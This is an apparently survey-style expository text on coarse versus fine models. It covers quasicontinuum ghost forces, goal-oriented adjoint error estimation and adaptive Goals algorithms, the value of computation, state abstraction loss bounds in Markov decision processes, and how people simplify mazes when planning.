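Atoms in a crystal mostly stay where they are, which ought to make coupling the two levels easier. The quasicontinuum method keeps individual atoms near a defect and treats the rest as a continuous elastic material. *Multiscale Modeling of Physical Phenomena* (Oden, Prudhomme and colleagues, 2006) lists its uses in studying fracture and the dents that tiny probes make in metals.

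The original version adds up the energies of the two regions, and at their border it produces "ghost forces". Take a row of atoms in which each interacts with its nearest neighbours and with the atoms two places away, and stretch it evenly. Every atom should stay in balance. But the continuum model has no links two places long. It represents their energy by stretching the gaps between adjacent atoms, which gives the right total for an even stretch but applies the forces to different atoms. If each long link has a tension of 2, the forces on the two atoms on either side of the border come out as

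−1, +1, +1, −1

instead of zero. They add up to zero, so the method conserves momentum, and it has an energy function too. (The circuit argument doesn't apply, because no atom changes model.) *An Analysis of the Effect of Ghost Force Oscillation on Quasicontinuum Error* (2008) makes the point that conservation doesn't prevent ghost forces. A separate check does detect them: engineers apply an even stretch and see whether any atom feels a force, which they call a patch test.

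The remedies have drawbacks. *Stability, Instability, and Error of the Force-based Quasicontinuum Approximation* (2009) compares several of them. One changes the energies of atoms near the border, but removes ghost forces only when interactions are short-ranged. A more general version could in theory remove all ghost forces, but at the time researchers had worked it out only for flat borders. The force-based method gives each atom the force from its own region's model. It passes the patch test with a border of any shape, but it has no energy function.

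Researchers are still working on both routes. *Formulation and Analysis of Blended Atomistic to Higher-Order Continuum Coupling Methods* (2025) mixes the atomistic and continuum descriptions gradually across a wider zone and uses a more accurate continuum model. It develops an energy-based version and a force-based version, and the force-based version avoids an obstacle that limits the accuracy of the energy-based one.

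Moving atoms cause a different problem, because short waves bounce off the coarse region. Suppose that region has one node for every ten atoms. The shortest wave it can carry is 20 atoms long, so a wave five atoms long that leaves a crack tip can't enter and is reflected. The simulation may conserve energy perfectly and still trap it around the crack, making the atoms there too hot. Oden and colleagues report that the bridging-scale method, which splits the motion into a coarse part and a fine part, reduced these reflections in preliminary tests.

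In principle, the memory equations described earlier give an exact remedy. The atoms missing from the coarse region would have carried the wave away, and the equations represent their effect on the border atoms as a memory term plus noise. But the wave's energy then leaves the fine region, and if the coarse model has no variable for heat, the combined model no longer accounts for that energy.

### Writing a handover rule

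An agent that switches between models instead of running them together faces the same choices. Its handover rule has to specify which quantities to conserve and how to rank them if it can't conserve them all.

Suppose the grower's two rooms are at 20 and 100 degrees in the evening, and it is 20 degrees outdoors. The night model tracks only the mean, which falls from 60 to 50 by morning. The grower also wrote down the evening difference of 80 degrees. Combining that difference with the morning mean puts the rooms at 10 and 90, but an unheated room can't get colder than the air outside. If the grower uses only the mean, it allows both rooms to be at 50, which loses the difference altogether.

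A better rule keeps the mean exactly and lets the difference shrink as the rooms cool. If both rooms lose heat at the same relative rate, the difference shrinks in proportion to the mean's excess over the outdoor temperature. That excess has fallen by a quarter, from 40 degrees to 30, so the difference falls from 80 to 60, which puts the rooms at 20 and 80. The number of rooms above 90 has really dropped from one to zero, so a rule that conserved the count would have been wrong. But the filled-in difference still matters to the grower's goal. Warming each room by 15 degrees would bring the second to 95, whereas a grower who had filled in (50, 50) would expect both to reach only 65 and might not heat them.

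## How can one tell that a model is too coarse for its purpose?

Engineers use goal-oriented error estimation to estimate a coarse model's error in a single quantity of interest without running the fine model and comparing the answers. Anyone with the resources to run the fine model wouldn't need the coarse one. They put the coarse solution into the fine model's equations and calculate how far it is from satisfying each one. They then weight each of these shortfalls, which together are called the residual, by its effect on the quantity of interest. The weights are called the adjoint solution. The method saves work because checking a solution against equations takes much less computation than solving them.

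### Two rooms and one heater

Suppose a house has a study with a heater and a bedroom without one. Let *s* and *b* be their temperatures above the outdoor temperature, in units of 30 degrees. Each room loses one unit of heat to the outdoors per unit of temperature, and one unit flows through the wall between the rooms per unit of difference. If the heater supplies one unit of heat, the steady temperatures satisfy

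2*s* − *b* = 1 (study)

−*s* + 2*b* = 0 (bedroom).

The solution is *s* = 2/3 and *b* = 1/3, or 20 and 10 degrees above the outdoor temperature. A household that cares only about the study might drop the coupling between the rooms and use 2*s* = 1 and 2*b* = 0. This amounts to assuming that the far side of the study's inner wall is as cold as the outdoors. The simplified equations give *s* = 1/2, or 15 degrees, which is too low by 1/6, or 5 degrees.

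Substituting the coarse solution (1/2, 0) into the fine equations gives the residual. The study's equation holds exactly. In the bedroom's equation, the left side is −1/2 instead of 0, because half a unit of heat flows in through the wall and nothing carries it away. The residual is therefore (0, 1/2).

The adjoint solution is the rise in the study's temperature for each extra unit of heat in each room. Heat added to the study raises it by 2/3 per unit, and heat added to the bedroom raises it by 1/3. Weighting the residual gives

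0 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6,

which is exactly the error.

This works for any linear model. Write the fine equations as *Au* = *f*, the quantity of interest as *Q*(*u*) = *q*·*u*, and the coarse solution as *u*₀. The adjoint solution *p* satisfies *A*ᵀ*p* = *q*, where *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns swapped. Then

*Q*(*u*) − *Q*(*u*₀) = *q*·(*u* − *u*₀) = *p*·*A*(*u* − *u*₀) = *p*·(*f* − *Au*₀),

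and *f* − *Au*₀ is the residual.

Oden and colleagues point out that in a linear model the exact adjoint also gives the quantity directly, since *Q*(*u*) = *p*·*f*. In the house, the study's temperature is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3. A household that had the exact adjoint wouldn't need the coarse model, so the method saves work only if an approximate adjoint is good enough.

### When the coarse model hides its own error

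The cheapest approximate adjoint comes from the coarse model itself. In the house, that model gives weights of (1/2, 0), because without the coupling, heat in the bedroom never reaches the study. The estimated error is then

0 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 0,

although the study's temperature is wrong by a quarter. Dropping the coupling caused the error, and it also removed the evidence that the error matters.

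A coarse adjoint misses more of the error for some quantities than for others. If the household cared about the bedroom instead, the coarse weights would be (0, 1/2) and the estimate would be 1/4, against a true error of 1/3. That estimate would be enough to show that the model was inadequate.

A similar failure is well known in numerical analysis. Granzow, Bond and colleagues (2025) write in *A Note on the Reliability of Goal-Oriented Error Estimates* that the error estimate is "erroneously zero" if the analyst computes the adjoint with the same finite elements as the solution. Analysts therefore usually compute the adjoint with a more accurate method. *Splitting Schemes for ODEs with Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (2026) states more generally that the estimate is sharp only when the approximate adjoint is close to the exact one, which is usually unknown.

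In *Goal-oriented modelling-error estimation for hierarchical models of a different type*, Cnossen (2007) observes that solving for the fine adjoint to estimate modelling error takes as much computation as solving the fine model. The method therefore saves time only with the coarse adjoint, which gave worse estimates than the fine adjoint in Cnossen's tests on fluid flow.

One option between the two is for the household to check the coarse adjoint as it checked the coarse solution, by putting (1/2, 0) into the fine adjoint equations. The equations are off by 1/2 in the bedroom, so the weights there may be wrong. Running that mismatch through the coarse model adds 1/4 to the bedroom's weight. The improved weights, (1/2, 1/4), give an estimated error of 1/8, three-quarters of the true error, without the household having to solve the fine model. But the check requires the fine equations, so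 an agent that has forgotten that the rooms share a wall can't run it.

### Nonlinear models

Roland Becker and Rolf Rannacher developed this approach as the dual-weighted residual method ("dual" is another word for adjoint). They used it for numerical error, which comes from solving equations only approximately. Oden and Prudhomme (2002), in *Estimation of Modeling Error in Computational Mechanics*, extended it to modelling error, which comes from using the wrong equations. Their result covers nonlinear models:

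error in *Q* = residual weighted by the adjoint + higher-order terms.

The higher-order terms contain squares and higher powers of the errors in the solution and the adjoint. They vanish when the equations and the quantity are linear. Otherwise they are small when the coarse model is nearly right but can be large when it isn't.

Jha and Oden (2022), in *Goal-oriented a-posteriori estimation of model error as an aid to parameter estimation*, give an example in which the coarse model is far off. Their fine model is a nonlinear diffusion equation on a square, their coarse model is a linear one, and the quantity of interest is the total of the solution over the square. The coarse model gives 0.336 and the fine model 0.116, so the error is −0.219. The residual weighted by the fine adjoint gives an estimate of −0.207. Jha and Oden also solved a linear approximation to the fine equations for the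 error itself, which takes less computation than the nonlinear problem, and got −0.213. They state that some version of the fine problem must still be solved.

The adjoint also shows where a coarse model needs to be accurate. *A Review of Goal-Oriented Error Estimation and Adaptive Methods* (Prudhomme, 2015) uses the example of a hanging cable, where the quantity of interest is the sag at the midpoint. The adjoint at each point along the cable is the effect that a unit load there has on this sag. It is largest in the middle and falls linearly to zero at the ends. A load a tenth of the way along has one-fifth of the effect it would have at the centre, so an error in the cable's weight matters much less there. If the quantity of interest were the slope at one end, the adjoint would be largest near that end.

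To calculate a residual, one needs a fine state to put into the fine equations. If the coarse model has different variables, one must fill in the missing detail, a step called disaggregation. Oden and colleagues discuss a base model made of atoms and a coarse model that treats the material as continuous. There, one must use the continuous solution to assign a position to every atom before checking the forces on the atoms. The estimate therefore measures the combined error of the coarse model and the disaggregation rule, so a bad rule can make a good coarse model look poor.

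### Separating modelling error from numerical error

Computers rarely solve even the coarse equations exactly, so a computed answer usually contains both kinds of error:

total error = (fine answer − exact coarse answer) + (exact coarse answer − computed coarse answer).

Suppose a program approximately solves the household's coarse equations and gets 0.48 for the study. The total error is 0.187, of which 0.167 is modelling error and 0.02 is numerical error. A more precise solver can remove only the numerical error.

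Modeling error and numerical error can also cancel. If an inaccurate solver returned 0.60, the total error would be only 0.067, and solving the same equations accurately would increase it to 0.167. Someone who judged the model by its total error could conclude that the better solver had made it worse. Oden and colleagues avoid this by estimating the total error from the computed solution, estimating the numerical error by standard methods, and subtracting the second from the first to estimate the modeling error.

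### The Goals algorithm

Once an engineer can estimate the error, the next task is to reduce it without using the fine model everywhere. Oden and colleagues describe a family of procedures for this, which they call Goals algorithms. They use "surrogate" for the coarse model that stands in for the base model. The steps are:

1. **Divide.** Split the region that the base model describes into parts.
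2. **Solve the surrogate.** Build a coarse model, for example by homogenization, and compute both its solution and its adjoint.
3. **Estimate the error.** Weight the residual by the coarse adjoint, and add an estimate of what the coarse adjoint leaves out. The way to get this estimate depends on the problem.
4. **Test.** If the estimated error is within the chosen tolerance, stop.
5. **Choose where to add detail.** Otherwise, start with the parts that overlap the place where the quantity is measured. These parts form the "domain of influence".
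6. **Add detail.** Use the base model inside the domain of influence. The local version of the algorithm solves only that domain and keeps the surrogate's solution everywhere else. The global version solves the whole region again, with the base model inside the domain and the surrogate outside.
7. **Estimate again.** Use the improved adjoint to estimate the original error again, then subtract the amount by which the quantity has changed. If the original error was about 10 and the quantity has moved 7 in the right direction, about 3 remains.
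8. **Test again.** Stop if this is within the tolerance.
9. **Expand.** Otherwise, calculate how much each remaining part contributes to an upper bound on the error. Add the parts whose contribution exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest one, and return to step 6.

The two-room house shows why the last step matters. Adding detail only in the study would leave its temperature at 1/2, because the study's equation already holds and the fault is in the bedroom. Ranking rooms by the residual times the coarse adjoint wouldn't pick out the bedroom, because the coarse adjoint gives it zero weight. Oden and Vemaganti's *Estimation of Local Modeling Error and Goal-Oriented Adaptive Modeling of Heterogeneous Materials* describes an earlier version of the algorithm, which ranks parts by a score that includes the estimated error in the solution times the estimated error in the adjoint. Both the solution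 and the adjoint have a residual of 1/2 in the bedroom, so a score built from those residuals would select it.

Other procedures adapt the coarse model rather than just replacing parts of it. *A duality-based optimization approach for model adaptivity in heterogeneous multiscale problems* (2016) treats model choice as an optimisation problem in which the best model minimises the local error indicators.

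### A composite under load

Oden and colleagues tested both versions on a part made of a soft material with stiff cylinders scattered through it at random. The cylinders take up 30% of the volume and are more than 20 times as stiff as the material around them. The part stands on a fixed base with a load on top. The quantity of interest is the vertical strain, averaged over a circle of radius 1.7 cm near the base and over the uncertain properties of the cylinders. The surrogate is a uniform material of intermediate stiffness.

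| Step | Error, local version | Estimate ÷ true error | Error, global version | Estimate ÷ true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform surrogate | 73% | 1.22 | 73% | 1.22 |
| 1 | 61% | 1.07 | 20% | 1.31 |
| 2 | 61% | 1.10 | 15% | 1.49 |
| 3 | 56% | 1.08 | 13% | 1.40 |

The initial estimate was only 22% too high, even though it used the adjoint of a badly wrong surrogate. It avoided the failure in the two-room house because it included an allowance, calculated from the actual stiffness at each point, for the errors in both coarse solutions.

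The local version estimated its error accurately but reduced it little. It solves the fine model inside a small domain whose boundary still moves as the uniform-material model predicts, so errors from outside persist there. The global version lets the detailed part and the rest of the material affect each other. It solves a larger problem and reduces the error much faster, though 13% remained after three steps.

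Local detail can be enough in other cases. Oden and Vemaganti tested the local version on a composite with inclusions ten times as stiff as the surrounding material, divided into 42 cells. The uniform surrogate had an error of 351% in the average stress in one inclusion. Adding detail in the inclusion's own cell reduced the error to 6.7%, and adding it in three cells reduced it to 0.9%. Only two cells contributed much to the estimated error in the adjoint, so detail outside the inclusion's neighbourhood mattered very little. Oden and Vemaganti warn that materials reinforced with long fibres may need a much larger detailed region, because effects travel further along the fibres.

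### Pressing a tip into a crystal

In the other main test, Oden and colleagues simulated a rigid tip pressing into a thin aluminium film in 30 steps. One layer of the film contains about 500,000 atoms. The surrogate, the quasicontinuum method, tracks only some of these atoms. The quantity of interest is the force on the tip, which drops when a dislocation (a line along which the crystal has slipped) forms beneath it. Because the residual uses the forces in the full atomic model, it also reflects errors from ghost forces.

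With its recommended settings, the ordinary quasicontinuum method made the film too stiff and produced the dislocation one step too early. The Goals algorithm, with a tolerance of 5%, added tracked atoms wherever the estimated contribution to the error was large. It followed the reference curve closely and kept the error within 5% except at the third step and the final step.

The reference was also an approximation. Solving for every atom would have taken too much computation, so the researchers used a quasicontinuum solution that tracked far more atoms than they thought necessary. The 5% is therefore the difference between two versions of the same method, and it doesn't include any error they share. In most steps the estimate was higher than the measured error, which is safer than being too low, but Oden and colleagues say they haven't proved it will always be higher.

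The researchers also estimated errors in a moving system, a chain of about 800 atoms with an atomistic model for the middle 140 and a coarse model for the rest. They estimated the error in the average displacement at the centre at the end of the run. A wave starts in the middle and travels outwards, and the residual becomes large when the wave's short ripples cross into the coarse region. The adjoint runs backwards in time from the final measurement. It is zero wherever a disturbance no longer has time to return to the centre, so late errors far away don't count. Most of the error came from a strip just outside the border, and extending the atomistic region over that strip, to about 200 atoms, removed nearly all of it. This result is less practical than it looks, because the researchers calculated the adjoint with the atomistic model throughout.

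### What the estimate cannot detect

All these estimates compare the coarse model with a base model, so they can't detect an error that the base model shares. For example, a coarse model fitted to a combat simulation without commanders may have an estimated error of zero and still be wrong about real battles. Oden and colleagues acknowledge that the base model is also imperfect and suggest tying the process to physical measurements.

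When the coarse model's parameters are better known than the fine model's, Jha and Oden use the estimates in the other direction, looking for fine parameters that make the estimated difference between the models small. In the diffusion example, this gave average values of 0.118 and 2.628 for two parameters, close to the 0.119 and 2.616 they obtained by solving the fine model every time. Matching one number can't by itself determine two parameters, so the result also depends on what the modeller assumed about them beforehand. Any error in the coarse model's answer also passes into the fine model's.

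A coarse model can satisfy the fine equations throughout a region and fail only at its edge. Suppose water enters a pipe at a temperature of 1, and a cooler holds the outlet at 0. A coarse model that ignores conduction along the pipe predicts a temperature of 1 everywhere. This prediction satisfies the fine equation at every point inside the pipe, so the residual there is zero, but it violates the condition at the outlet. Almost one unit of heat leaves there by conduction for each unit that the water carries in, however weakly the water conducts. Cnossen found it essential to include the residual at the boundary when the coarse model needs fewer boundary conditions than the fine one.

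The quantity of interest must also respond smoothly to small changes, because the adjoint is built from its rate of change. The grower's goal, the number of rooms above 90 degrees, fails this requirement. Suppose a coarse model puts a room at 89 degrees when the fine model would put it at 92. A tiny change in temperature near 89 degrees doesn't change the count, so the adjoint and the estimated error are both zero, even though the count is wrong by one. The grower should instead estimate the error in the room's temperature. An estimate of about 3 degrees would show that the room is probably over the threshold.

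The method can fail even for a smooth quantity. Granzow and colleagues proved that the standard estimate is zero, even with the exact adjoint, when the quantity is the energy of a solution, meaning the square of its gradient added up over the region. In their numerical test, the energy was about 670 and the computed value was off by 45.9, but every estimate of that error was smaller than 10⁻¹⁰. By construction, the error in a finite element solution has no first-order effect on the energy, so the whole error in the energy is in the second-order term, which the standard estimate omits. Including an approximation of that term makes the estimate reliable, provided that the richer solution used to calculate it has a smaller error in the energy than the original.

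Finally, someone has to specify the quantity whose error is being estimated. In a linear model, the household can use the same adjoint for every heater setting, but it needs another if it starts to care about the bedroom. In a nonlinear model, the adjoint also depends on the state of the system. An agent whose goal covers many kinds of decisions may therefore need many adjoints, and a small estimated error for one quantity is no evidence about the errors for others.

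### Guaranteed bounds

For some models, one can calculate a limit that the error can't exceed. In the two-room house, the error in the study's temperature equals the coarse-adjoint estimate plus a correction:

error = (coarse adjoint × residual) + (adjoint residual × error in both temperatures).

Each product is a sum over the two rooms. The first term is zero. In the second, the adjoint residual is (0, 1/2), and the errors in the two temperatures are unknown. Each room loses at least one unit of heat to the outdoors per unit of temperature, so a heat imbalance of 1/2 can't come from a temperature error larger than 1/2, where both are measured as the square root of the sum of squares over the rooms. The error in the study's temperature is therefore at most 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The true error is 1/6, so the bound is 50% too high, but it can't underestimate the error and doesn't require solving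 the fine model.

In larger problems, such bounds can be too loose to be useful. Oden and Vemaganti derived guaranteed upper and lower bounds for modelling error in elastic composites. In their 42-cell test, the bounds ran from about −7 to about 9 times the true error, so they didn't show whether the surrogate's stress was too high or too low. Simpler estimates without a guarantee were 0.70 to 1.06 times the true error. *Goal-Oriented Adaptive Modeling of Random Heterogeneous Media* (2018) extends the bounds to random materials, but likewise uses simpler estimates to decide where to add detail.

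Researchers have also derived guaranteed bounds for numerical error. *A posteriori goal-oriented bounds for the Poisson problem* (2021) does so for the equation that describes steady heat flow in a uniform material. These bounds show how large the error in solving an equation can be, but not whether it is the right equation to solve.

In the experiments in *Signed QoI Gaps for Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (Zhang, 2026), the guaranteed bound was up to several hundred times the true error, so an engineer who waited for it to fall below a tolerance would refine the grid far more than necessary. Zhang proposes using the difference between two estimates of the quantity of interest to decide when to stop refining. Both estimates come from the same calculations as the bound. One uses the temperature gradients in the approximate solution, and the other uses separately computed heat flows.

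If the true value is 10 and the two answers are 9 and 10.5, the gap between them is 1.5 and the larger error is 1. Whenever the true value is between the answers, the gap is between one and two times the larger error. But if the answers are 9 and 9.1, the gap is only 0.1, although both are wrong by about 1. In Zhang's experiments, the gap usually followed the error closely. Zhang used an extra version of the calculation for equations in which a local reaction term dominates. Since both answers come from the same equations, their agreement isn't evidence that those equations suit the purpose.

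### Using the estimate to choose actions

Many engineers now use neural networks as coarse models, training them on fine simulations to predict the results of new ones. The same residual methods apply, because engineers can put a network's prediction into the fine equations. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (2026) estimates a network's error by linearising those equations around its prediction. Engineers can also add the estimated error to the prediction to correct it. In a design problem in *From Theory to Application* (2025), networks with such a correction led to designs within 6% of those found with the fine model.

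In *Adapting neural operators for mechanics decisions under changing operating conditions*, Jha, Enakoutsa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a decision-maker can use an error estimate to judge which predictions to trust. They simulated two devices, a gripper and a small platform on four flexible legs that bend in a magnetic field. For the platform, a program chooses among 41 field settings to reach a requested position without straining the legs too much. A neural network predicts the result of every setting, and the program discards predictions whose estimated error is too large. The program also runs the fine model for four settings in each situation.

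The network was accurate under conditions like those it was trained on, but lost much of its accuracy when the stiffness and loads moved outside that range. Retraining it with 16 of the fine simulations collected along the way restored much of the lost accuracy and led to better choices, although the benefit varied between situations. The error estimates didn't improve as consistently. Even after the researchers refitted the estimator, the program still accepted some bad predictions and rejected some good ones. The study also didn't establish that using the estimates to pick the four settings for the fine model works better than picking them at random.

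## How much detail should a decision-maker pay for?

A finer model is worth using only if it could change the decision and the improvement would justify the extra time and computation. Knowing how wrong a coarse model is therefore isn't enough to decide whether to replace it. A household whose simplified model underestimates the temperature in the study by 5 degrees can ignore the error if it would choose the same heater setting with the correct temperature.

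The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of this choice around 1990. They treat a computation as an action an agent can take before its main decision. The value of the computation is how much it improves that decision on average, minus what the agent loses through the delay.

Suppose plan A is worth 10. Plan B is worth 5 or 13 with equal chance, and only a finer model can show which. B averages 9, so an agent without the finer model picks A and gets 10. With the finer model, it picks B when B is worth 13 and A otherwise, which averages 11.5. The finer model gains 1.5, so it is worth using only if the resources it takes are worth less than that. If B were worth 8.5 or 9.5 instead, the agent would pick A either way, so the finer model would gain nothing.

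An unreliable check can also be worth running. If a check on B is right 75% of the time, a favourable result raises B's average to 11 and the agent switches to B. The gain is 0.5, a third of the gain from a perfect check. If the check is right only 60% of the time, a favourable result raises B's average to just 9.8, so the agent picks A either way and gains nothing from the check. But two such checks together gain 0.14, because two favourable results raise B's average to about 10.5. An agent that values each check as if it were the last would run neither. Russell and Wefald accepted this kind of mistake to keep their rule simple, because working out the value of every sequence of computations could take longer than the decision itself.

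### Which states can an agent merge?

Researchers usually model long chains of decisions as a Markov decision process, a Markov chain in which an agent chooses an action at each step and receives a reward. The reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the discounted total can't exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The optimal value of an action is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

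A state abstraction groups states so that the agent treats each group as a single state. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarize five kinds from their earlier theory, ordered from the one that keeps the most detail to the one that keeps the least. Q-learning is a standard method of estimating action values from experience.

| What the states in a group share | Does planning with the groups find the best policy? | Does Q-learning with the groups find it? |
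|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and chances of moving to each group, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal value of every action | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the estimates may never settle |
| Best action only | Not always | Not always |

The grouping in the top row is a bisimulation, which extends the lumpability condition for Markov chains to include actions and rewards. For someone who wants to reach the tenth floor, two identical lifts on the same floor are bisimilar, because every button has the same effect in both. To find the coarsest bisimulation, a program first groups states that give the same rewards. It then splits any group whose members have different chances of moving to some other group, and repeats this until no group needs splitting.

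States that share only a best action can't safely be merged for planning. Suppose a traveller can board a train to the right city, worth 10, or a train to the wrong city, worth 0. The ticket to the wrong city costs 1 less. On either train, the best action is to stay seated until the last stop. If the traveller's model merges the two trains and averages their values, both appear to be worth 5, so the traveller buys the cheaper ticket and ends up 9 units worse off. Someone who already knew the best policy could record it using the merged states, but the traveller can't find it by planning with them.

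Walsh and colleagues show how much each kind of abstraction can simplify a small grid world. The agent's state consists of its coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Changing the colour or the counter wastes a step, and the penalty for changing the colour depends on the colour. An abstraction that preserves every action value must keep the colour, because the colour affects the value of a pointless action. One that preserves the best action and its value needs only X and Y. If the colour and counter have 100 settings each, dropping them reduces the 10,000 states at each position to one. An abstraction that preserves only the best action keeps just X, but planning with X alone gives a worse policy.

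To find out which states share a best action and its value, the agent generally has to solve the full problem, after which it no longer needs the abstraction for that problem. Walsh and colleagues accept this work because the agent can reuse the abstraction on later tasks. Finding a bisimulation requires only the fine model, but a bisimulation usually merges fewer states.

### How much value can merging lose?

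States rarely match exactly. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, generated a random problem with 100 states and found no two with the same optimal action values. They therefore let the agent merge states if the optimal value of each action differs by at most ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the resulting policy loses at most

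2ε/(1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps:

1. Averaging over a group introduces an error of at most ε at each step. These errors add up over the discounted future, so the coarse action values are off by at most ε/(1 − γ).
2. As with any coarse goal, a mistaken choice can cost up to twice this error, or 2ε/(1 − γ).
3. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ).

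With γ = 0.9, the bound is 200ε, so merging states whose action values differ by 0.01 can reduce what the agent earns by up to 2 out of a possible 10. Once ε reaches 0.05, the bound guarantees nothing, because the agent could never lose more than 10 anyway. For a more patient agent with γ = 0.99, this happens at ε = 0.005.

Abel and colleagues tested how merging states affects performance on five small problems, with γ = 0.95. In a grid of 40 cells where moving up is always best, they merged each row into one state, which left 10 states and didn't reduce performance. In a taxi problem, performance held until ε reached about 0.025, then fell sharply. Once merging removes information the taxi needs to deliver its passenger, the taxi earns no reward. Performance fell gradually in the random problem because it has many policies that are nearly as good as the best. The researchers solved each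 problem exactly before deciding which states to merge, so the results show how far these problems can be compressed, not how much work an agent would save.

A bound can also use differences that are visible in the fine model without solving it. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) measure the largest difference in reward between merged states, *r*, and the largest difference in their chances of moving to each group, *p* (added up over the groups). For a task of *H* steps, they bound the loss by a quantity that they call the representation scale:

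*Hr* + ½*H*²*p*.

An error in reward can recur at every step, so its effect grows with *H*. An error in the transition probabilities can put the agent in the wrong state for all the remaining steps, so its effect grows with *H*². If *r* and *p* are both 0.01, the representation scale is 0.6 out of a possible 10 for a task of 10 steps, but 51 out of a possible 100 for a task of 100 steps. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this bound is tight up to a constant factor. In the worst case, an agent that acts through the abstraction loses about this much every time it does the task, however much it practises.

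### Refining when practice stops helping

An agent doesn't have to choose one level of detail for good. In *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, Rosas (2026) proposes starting with a coarse abstraction and refining it during learning. The method splits the agent's error into two parts:

error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error)/(1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the coarse problem, and the abstraction error comes from the coarseness itself. With γ = 0.9, a learning error of 0.05 and an abstraction error of 0.02, the bound is 0.7. Practice that reduces the learning error to 0.02 lowers the bound to 0.4, but even perfect practice can't lower it below 0.2. Rosas therefore has the agent refine its abstraction once the learning error has fallen to about the size of the abstraction error.

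Rosas builds the abstractions using rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to work out how many bits they need to store a picture or sound at a given quality. Here the bits record the state and the action. The distortion is the difference in reward and future consequences between the real situation and the one that stands in for it. A program minimises

bits about the state + λ × bits about the action + β × distortion.

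A small β gives a coarse abstraction, and raising it adds detail. Compressing actions along with states can reveal regularities that grouping states alone would miss. For example, a walking robot can treat "advance the free leg" as one action, even though the leg it moves depends on which one is planted.

The table shows the effective share of state–action pairs that each method kept distinct in three small tasks. The adaptive method's figures are for the first abstraction that gave the best possible performance.

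| Task | Pairs | Exact merging of states | Exact merging of states and actions | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through four rooms | 1,664 | 100% | 95% | 32% |
| Driving a taxi | 3,006 | 100% | 33% | 16% |
| Fetching a key to open a door | 1,165 | 100% | 20% | 13% |

Exact bisimulation saved nothing in any of the tasks. The adaptive method could discard more detail because it allowed errors that didn't affect the best policy. Which detail was unnecessary depended on the task. In the four rooms, the method mostly merged states, and in the taxi problem it mostly merged actions, since picking up and dropping off matter in only a few places.

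In another test, an agent maintained a ring of computers and could reboot one at a time. As Rosas added computers, the agent needed a smaller share of the full information to reach 99% of full performance. All these problems were small enough to write out completely. In larger problems, the agent would have to estimate the abstraction error from samples, which Rosas leaves to future work.

### Choosing concepts a person can read

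In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) build coarse states from yes-or-no concepts that people can understand, such as "the ball is moving left". They count a concept as decision-relevant if an agent without it would confuse states that require different actions.

In one small example, an agent moves around a loop of four numbered places, and places 1 and 3 give a reward of 1 per step. The agent can use only one concept to tell the places apart. If it knows whether its place's number is even, it can stay at 1 or 3 and leave 2 or 4, which earns 9.5 on average. If it knows only whether the number is divisible by three, it must do the same thing at 1, 2 and 4, so it leaves place 1, where it should stay, and earns 9.1.

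Raman and colleagues' algorithm takes the action values of a trained agent and looks for a small set of concepts that separates states with different values. They tested it in four games and a simulation of insulin dosing, and let it use a quarter of the available concepts. When the agent could recognise every concept perfectly, the algorithm beat the best of three simpler selection rules in four of the five environments. Its lead ranged from 5% in a boxing game to 159% in balancing a pole, but it did poorly in Pong. They also prove that the algorithm minimises the worst difference in value between states that the chosen concepts don't separate. The proof relies on separating the most different states first, a requirement they relaxed in the experiments because it was too pessimistic.

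Adding a concept helps little if the agent often gets it wrong. In the pole-balancing game, an agent that recognised three concepts with 95% accuracy scored 77 out of 100, but at 85% accuracy it never scored above 43, however many concepts it used.

In a bird-identification task, the algorithm chose the same 112 of 312 concepts that earlier researchers had picked by hand. With only 80 concepts, its accuracy was within 0.6% of theirs. But a simple rule that picks the concepts that vary most between pictures did just as well, so this result isn't evidence that decision-relevance in particular is what matters.

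### How people simplify a maze

People seem to leave out detail in a similar way. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that a person planning a route considers only some of the obstacles. They define the value of a simplified picture *c* as

how well the plan made with *c* works in the real maze − the number of obstacles in *c*.

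Each step through the maze also costs 1, so an obstacle is worth considering if doing so saves more than one step.

In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes on a screen. Every maze had seven obstacles and a new start and goal. Afterwards, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. Ho and colleagues used their model to divide the 84 obstacles into those worth considering and those not worth considering. People were generally more aware of the obstacles in the first group.

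To test whether people simply remember the obstacles they passed, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still mattered for planning, for instance because they blocked a tempting alternative. After each maze, they showed 78 people two obstacles and asked which one had been in it. The model predicted both how often people were right and how confident they were.

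Two control groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. In one, 88 people looked at the mazes for as long as the planners had, but did an unrelated task. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along a planner's route. The model still helped explain the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what these groups remembered. In further experiments, people had to move the mouse over hidden obstacles to reveal them while planning, and the model predicted which ones they looked at. It also remained a significant predictor alongside ten alternatives, including distance from the route and standard methods of searching for a plan.

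The experiments don't explain how people find a good simplification with little effort. To calculate the model's predictions, the researchers made a plan for each of the 128 possible subsets of the seven obstacles. A person who did this would work much harder than one who planned once with all seven. Ho and colleagues say the procedure isn't meant to describe what happens in the mind.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) presents a model in which people build up their picture of the maze while they plan. It fits the data from the two mouse experiments better than the original model. Its predictions of which obstacles people would reveal correlate at 0.88 and 0.95 with what people did, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the original.

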